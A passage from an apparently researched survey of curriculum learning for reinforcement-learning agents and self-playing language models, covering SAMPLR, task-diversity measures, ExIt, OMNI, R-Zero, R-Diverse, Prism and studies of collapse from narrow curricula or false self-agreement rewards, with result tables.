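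Their method, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), lets the teacher choose icy tracks but corrects what the student learns from each step:

1. The student drives on a track chosen by robust PLR.
2. Before each step, the method copies the car's exact physical state into a second simulator.
3. In the second simulator, it redraws the ice on the road ahead, using the true odds given the ice the student has already met.
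4. It applies the student's action there, and uses the resulting reward and next state for training and for scoring the track.

In the experiment, the share of icy road tiles varied from track to track and averaged 1 in 16, or about 6%. If 4 of the first 10 tiles are icy, the estimate for the rest of the track becomes (1 + 4)/(16 + 10), or 19%. The student therefore learns to expect more ice after meeting some, but less than the 40% it has met so far.

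Jiang and colleagues trained students for 5 million steps and tested them on copies of Formula One circuits. In the "Robust PLR, true odds" column, the ice was redrawn at its natural rate for each track. The figures are average returns over ten runs.

| Ice in the test | Uniform sampling | Robust PLR | Robust PLR, true odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural rate | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
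| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

At the natural rate of ice, SAMPLR does no better than the simpler repair, and both clearly beat plain robust PLR. SAMPLR does better on tracks with much more ice than normal, where the differences are statistically clear from 40% upwards. SAMPLR didn't make the student too cautious in ordinary conditions.

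Plain robust PLR gave the student less ice than uniform sampling did, so it did not produce the overcautious driver that the example suggests. Ice was probably less common because ice-free tracks allow higher returns, and estimated regret grows with returns. A curriculum can therefore make a rare danger seem even rarer, and its designer may not be able to predict the direction of the bias.

SAMPLR requires a simulator that can restart from any exact state, and it needs the true odds or an estimate of them from data. The racing experiment used a perfect second simulator and the exact odds. This separates the value of the correction from errors in a learned model, but it makes the task easier than most real ones. The evidence comes only from the fruit game and a racing game with added ice.

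The correction doesn't solve the T-maze problem. Jiang and colleagues assume that the curriculum includes some practice on every level that can occur in use. Beukman and colleagues point out that a teacher that favors levels with irreducible regret can break this assumption by putting all the practice on a few levels.

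## When do curricula collapse into a narrow set of tasks?

Curricula tend to collapse when the score measures how hard each task is but not how similar the tasks are to one another. This can happen even if every score is accurate. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 near-copies of a task that the student solves half the time, along with 50 unrelated tasks that it solves 30% of the time. Learnability, the success rate multiplied by the failure rate, is 0.25 for each copy and 0.21 for each of the other tasks. A teacher that keeps the 100 highest-scoring tasks will keep only copies, and one that samples in proportion to the score will choose copies 96% of the time.

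If the copies are all one task, the collapse corrects itself. Practice on any copy raises the solve rate on all of them, so their scores fall together and the teacher moves on. When Jiang and colleagues introduced Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), they warned that replay could collapse to a few levels unless every level's score falls as the student revisits it.

The scores don't always fall, because luck may decide the outcome or each near-copy of a task may need a little practice of its own. A student that can collect six pieces of wood may still fail to collect seven, so the teacher always has another copy at the edge of the student's ability. A generator rewarded for tasks that the student solves about half the time can also make each new copy slightly harder as the student improves.

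### How to measure variety

The simplest measure is the number of distinct tasks the student has trained on. It is easy to inflate, because changing one number in a maths problem produces a distinct problem.

Coverage is harder to inflate. Researchers divide the task space into groups and count how many groups the training tasks fall into. For maths problems, they can form the groups with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. But a single task is enough to cover a group. Entropy takes the proportions into account. If a share qₖ of the tasks falls into group k, the entropy is

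H = −Σₖ qₖ log₂ qₖ

and 2^H is the number of equally common groups that would have the same entropy. If one of ten groups holds 91% of the tasks and the others hold 1% each, coverage is complete, but 2^H is only about 1.6. The *Vendi score* applies the same idea to the similarities between individual tasks, so it needs no groups. It is 1 when all the tasks are identical and equals the number of tasks when they have nothing in common.

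Another way to measure task diversity is the average distance between task embeddings, but it can miss severe narrowing. If a teacher picks ten tasks at random out of 1,000 and trains the agent only on those, the average distance between two different training tasks stays about the same, even though 99% of the tasks are no longer used.

### Repeating the high scorers

Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025), in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, found that selecting tasks by score can narrow training even without a generator. Their method, ExIt, trains a language model to revise its own answers. The teacher stores the model's past attempts, scores them by the variance of the rewards in a GRPO group, and keeps the highest scorers. The model continues from a stored attempt, either to improve it or to try a clearly different approach. The full method also gives more weight to answers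 that differ from the rest of their group.

The researchers compared ExIt with ordinary GRPO and with partial versions, one of which only selected tasks by score. They used competition maths, conversations in which the model has to call software tools, and machine-learning contests. These are average scores over three runs, measured after the models had revised their answers:

| Training | Maths | Tool use | Machine learning |
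|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 18.7% | 73.5% | 48.0% |
| Selection only | 18.8% | 75.4% | 53.0% |
| Selection and improvement | 19.6% | 75.5% | 47.8% |
| Also different approaches | 20.1% | 76.8% | 57.3% |
| Full ExIt | 20.4% | 76.4% | 58.6% |

The selection-only version trained on far fewer distinct tasks than ordinary GRPO because it kept repeating the high-scoring tasks. The versions that turned past attempts into new tasks recovered much of the lost variety. The average embedding distance was 0.56 for both the original and the selected tasks, so it did not reflect the narrowing.

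Selection alone did no better than ordinary GRPO in maths. Its leads in the other two columns were small compared with the variation between runs, and it had a lower success rate than GRPO over whole tool-use conversations.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the loss of variety may explain why selection alone trailed full ExIt, but the evidence is thin. Full ExIt's lead stands out from the variation between runs only in maths, where it is 1.6 points. About two thirds of that lead comes from revision, which added 2.0 points for full ExIt and 0.9 for selection alone. Before revision, the two were only half a point apart. The selection-only version had never practised revising, so full ExIt may have done better mainly because it trained on what the test measured.

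### Variants that are learnable but trivial

Curricula based on learning progress can also get stuck on trivial variants of a task. Zhang and colleagues tested this in the game Crafter. They started with 15 tasks, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe, and added 90 that only changed a quantity, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks that the student always failed.

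OMNI combines learning progress with a language model's judgement of which tasks are interesting. The language model takes a list of tasks the student already does well and predicts which others people would find worth learning next. The teacher then multiplies the sampling weight of every uninteresting task by 0.001. If all 105 tasks showed equal progress, perfect predictions would raise the share of practice on the 15 main tasks from 14% to over 99%.

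The researchers also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks of up to five instructions each, and AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen. The table gives the median number of tasks learned across ten runs. A task counts as learned when its success rate reaches 20%, or exceeds 60% in the kitchen.

| Tasks | Uniform sampling | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 main tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
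| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, most of learning progress's lead over uniform sampling came from skipping the impossible tasks, and the filter extended that lead by 27 tasks. OMNI's students also learned more of the trivial variants, about 68 of 90 against 46, although the curriculum was designed to avoid these tasks. Skills learned on the main tasks evidently carried over to the variants. Replacing the language model with the researchers' own labels gave almost the same results, so the model's judgements were good enough here.

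The Crafter test favors the filter because the researchers added the kind of variants it removes. They got similar results when they used combinations of existing tasks, or existing tasks under different names, as distractions.

The kitchen result needs more caution because the methods didn't choose from the same set of tasks. The task space is infinite, so OMNI had GPT-4 propose new tasks and write the code that checks them. The other two methods used random combinations of up to ten stages, most of them too hard. Each method's count also includes only tasks it had sampled, so the students didn't take a common test. The 13 tasks are good evidence that GPT-4 can propose tasks a student can learn, but they don't show how its choices would compare with those made by learning progress from the same list.

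CENIE (Teoh and colleagues, 2024) adds novelty to regret without a language model. It gives a level a higher score if the student's situations and actions there are unlike those from earlier training. Cho and colleagues report that TRACED did better than CENIE on courses for the two-legged walker. However, they compared success on test courses, which doesn't show which method's curriculum was more varied.

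### When a model writes its own problems

A generator can cause narrowing even if the teacher never chooses from a pool. In recent experiments, one copy of a language model acts as the teacher and writes questions, while another acts as the student and answers them. R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the usual starting point. Each round goes like this:

1. The teacher writes questions, and the student answers each one several times.
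2. Nobody supplies correct answers, so the student's most common answer takes their place. If a share s of the answers agree with it, the teacher's reward is the smaller of s and 1−s, which is highest when half of them agree.
3. The teacher loses some reward if the question's wording resembles that of many others in the same batch.
4. After a few GRPO updates, the teacher writes a new set of questions, and the system keeps those with middling agreement.
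5. The student trains on these questions and earns a reward for every answer that matches the most common one.

When a type of question earns above-average reward, GRPO makes it more common, and this compounds. If a type starts at 10% of the teacher's questions and each update multiplies its odds by 1.5, it makes up 86% after ten updates. As long as the teacher can keep adjusting the difficulty, only the repetition penalty counteracts this.

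*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's repetition penalty fell during training while repetition rose. GPT-4o compared new questions with the three most similar earlier ones, and the share it judged to be repeats rose from 71% to 84%. The penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the teacher can return to old ones without being penalized. It also compares only their wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts as different from one about cars and wheels, even if the same calculation solves both.

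R-Diverse has a second language model translate each question into a short program with neutral variable names. It then compares the embeddings of the programs, which should reflect the method of solution more than the story in the question. The teacher loses reward when its questions are similar to others in the current batch or to those in a memory bank from earlier rounds. Old questions also make up 30% of the student's training set. With these changes, the share of questions that repeated earlier ones fell only from 59% to 53%.

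The table gives average scores on seven maths tests for students of two sizes, measured in billions of parameters:

| Student | Untrained | R-Zero, three rounds | R-Zero, five rounds | R-Diverse, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 52.6 |
| 8 billion | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 56.5 |

The smaller student lost almost all of its gains from R-Zero, while the larger one lost less than a third. Both students kept improving with R-Diverse. For the smaller student, removing the memory bank from R-Diverse lowered the final average to 49.6, and removing the comparison of programs lowered it to 50.5, so either component alone prevented most of the decline.

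R-Diverse's questions also stayed at the right difficulty. In each round, the student that the teacher had trained against solved between 47% and 51% of a sample of 200 new questions. A teacher that repeated itself could have produced the same solve rates, so they are not enough on their own to detect this kind of collapse.

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, measured coverage instead of repetition. Mishra sorted about 12,500 existing maths problems into 128 groups by their embeddings, then assigned each of the teachers' questions to the nearest group. The third column of the table is 2^H, where H is the reported entropy.

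| Teacher | Groups used, of 128 | Equivalent number of equal groups | Share in the ten largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 89 | 31 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 13 | 79.5% |
| Prism | 107 | 56 | 42.4% |

R-Zero's training more than halved the effective number of question groups. A single group held 951 questions, over a third of the total, and almost all of these asked for the smallest n at which one polynomial becomes divisible by another.

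Prism, Mishra's method, gives the teacher a reward of

g(p) · (1 + 5e^(−n/n̄))

where n is a running count of the questions in the same group and n̄ is the average count over all groups. The factor g(p) is highest when 75% of the student's answers agree and zero outside the range from 50% to 90%. A question from an almost unused group earns up to six times g(p), one from an average group earns 2.8 times, and one from a heavily used group earns hardly any bonus. Because the bonus multiplies g(p), a question of unsuitable difficulty earns nothing, however rare its subject. The counts carry over from one round to the next.

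Prism's wider coverage is expected, because Mishra measured it with the same groups and embeddings that Prism's reward used. The evidence that R-Zero narrowed is stronger, since its training didn't use these groups. On seven maths tests, the 4-billion-parameter student averaged 52.5 with Prism and 49.9 with R-Zero. Mishra reports retraining R-Zero under the same conditions as Prism, but five of R-Zero's seven scores match Li and colleagues' figures to the second decimal place, so they may be earlier published results.

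### Collapse through false rewards

When a curriculum is narrow but its rewards are correct, the student gets better at the few tasks it practises and stops improving at the rest. Wrong rewards cause a different failure, in which more training makes the student worse even at the tasks it practises. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these failures and recommends evaluating the quality of a system's tasks separately from the reliability of its feedback.

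*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) stud了 false rewards in a system where the teacher writes a short Python program and the student predicts its output. A filter normally admits a program to the training pool only if it runs and gives the same output twice. The researchers switched this filter on and off and varied the rewards. The student earned reward either for predicting the actual output or for agreeing with its own other answers. The teacher earned more when the student did badly, judged either by the actual output or by the output the teacher had claimed.

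A repeat of the experiment used a small artificial language for arithmetic, in which every valid program has exactly one output. Before training, the model got about 14% right in Python and 53% in the artificial language.

| Teacher's reward uses | Student's reward uses | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output | Actual output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Actual output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
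| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Actual output | Actual output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Claimed output | Actual output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Actual output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, removing the filter ruined the student's performance regardless of the reward. In the artificial language, it did so only when the reward depended on agreement, while students rewarded for the actual output stayed close to their starting performance.

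When the student is rewarded for agreement, each of its 16 answers earns a reward equal to the fraction of the 16 that match it. If all 16 are the same wrong answer, each earns full reward and every advantage is zero, so training gives no signal to correct the error. In the Python runs, the gap between agreement and accuracy reached almost 100 percentage points within about 200 steps, so the student was nearly always unanimous and wrong.

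When the reward depends on a program's actual output, the problem is programs that have no definite output. The unfiltered teacher wrote Python programs whose results depended on things like random ordering, so the student had nothing stable to learn from them. The artificial language rules out such programs.

Giving the teacher access to the actual outputs didn't prevent collapse when the student was rewarded for agreement. In Python, the student collapsed faster with this teacher than with one that relied on its own claims. Pu and colleagues think this is because the better-informed teacher wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the student to reach agreement. In the artificial language, though, the student with the better-informed teacher ended with higher accuracy, 38% against 18%.

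In another test, a fraction of the failed programs also passed the filter, with the claimed output and agreement used as rewards. Accuracy in Python was 67.4% with a strict filter, 65.1% when 20% of the failed programs got through, and 0.4% when 40% did. The damage at 40% was not apparent on a broader mix of tests, where the score was still slightly above its starting value.

The effect of the leak's timing is harder to explain. Letting 5% through the filter from the start barely changed the final accuracy. But when training began with a strict filter and the 5% leak started after 150 steps, accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, against 68.6% without a leak. Starting with a strict filter should not make things worse, so results probably vary a good deal between runs.

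Useful tasks ran short even with a strict filter. Late in training, less than 1% of the teacher's proposals entered the pool, and learning stalled once the student had exhausted the tasks already there. Relaxing the filter didn't help. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to the requirement that tasks suit the student's level.

A lack of variety and rewards for wrong answers may both have contributed to R-Zero's decline, since its student is rewarded for agreeing with itself. R-Diverse kept that kind of reward and still improved for five rounds, so the lack of variety was probably a large part of the problem. Checking a sample of the training answers against an independent source would help to tell the two causes apart. If the student's agreement with itself rises while its accuracy falls, it is being rewarded for wrong answers.

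### What each remedy preserves

Staleness weights and random draws preserve variety only among tasks that the pool or generator already offers. A staleness weight brings every stored task back eventually, but if 900 of 1,000 stored tasks are near-copies, about 90% of the practice it assigns goes to copies. Random draws likewise favor the kinds of task the generator produces most often. In the lava grid, ACCEL's buffer stayed more varied when it was larger and took in some fresh levels, but the two changes were made together, so their effects can't be separated.

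When the task generator is a trained model, sampling from it at random produces tasks only as varied as the model's output has become. Mishra therefore restarted the generator, or teacher, in each round as a copy of the latest student, so that it didn't inherit the previous teacher's biases. On a test of 500 maths problems, scores were 79.6% with neither the restart nor the coverage bonus, 79.1% with the restart alone, 80.5% with the bonus alone, and 81.0% with both. The highest and lowest scores differ by about ten problems, which is too few to rank the versions confidently.

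Novelty bonuses preserve the kind of variety they measure. Prism's bonus kept more groups in use, but its effect on the student depended on its weight. The student scored 81.0% on the same test with a weight of 5, but 78.3% with a weight of 1 and 78.8% with a weight of 8, both below R-Zero's score. Mishra suggests that too large a bonus leads the teacher to favor obscure subjects over good questions, though these differences are also small.

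A more basic objection, from Zhang and colleagues, is that a system trained to maximise a fixed measure of novelty may learn to produce superficial differences. They expect the same problem if a generator is trained to satisfy a language model's judgement of what is interesting. Their Crafter test couldn't show whether this happens, because the list of tasks was fixed.

An archive keeps new tasks different from old ones, which a penalty within a single batch cannot do. It can also help the student retain skills. When Li and colleagues stopped mixing old questions into the student's training, the final maths average fell from 52.6 to 51.2, and they suspect that the student had forgotten some earlier material. However, an archive depends on a good measure of similarity between tasks. Comparing questions by translating them into programs works for maths but would be difficult for creative writing.

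Outside data can widen the range of a generator that is narrow from the start. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several language models write 1,000 queries each without examples. DeepSeek-V4's set was the most varied, with a Vendi score of 12.0, and GPT-5.5's scored 11.1. A collection of 175 existing instructions scored 20.0. New queries generated from the whole collection scored 29.1, while those generated from one or a few examples were only about as varied as the collection.

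Yu and colleagues measured only the queries and didn't train a student on them. R-Few and SPICE both give the teacher outside material and train a student on the questions it writes. R-Few shows the teacher some human-written examples, and SPICE has it write questions about passages from documents. In the results Mishra collected for the 4-billion-parameter student, R-Few averaged 49.1 on the seven maths tests when it used the larger of two sets of examples, and SPICE averaged 50.6, both close to R-Zero's 49.9. SPICE did much better than the others on one hard test, the 2025 AIME competition, scoring 19.1% against 12.9% for Prism and 9.6% for R-Zero. However, that test has only 30 questions, and the training conditions may have differed because the figures for R-Few and SPICE come from earlier publications.
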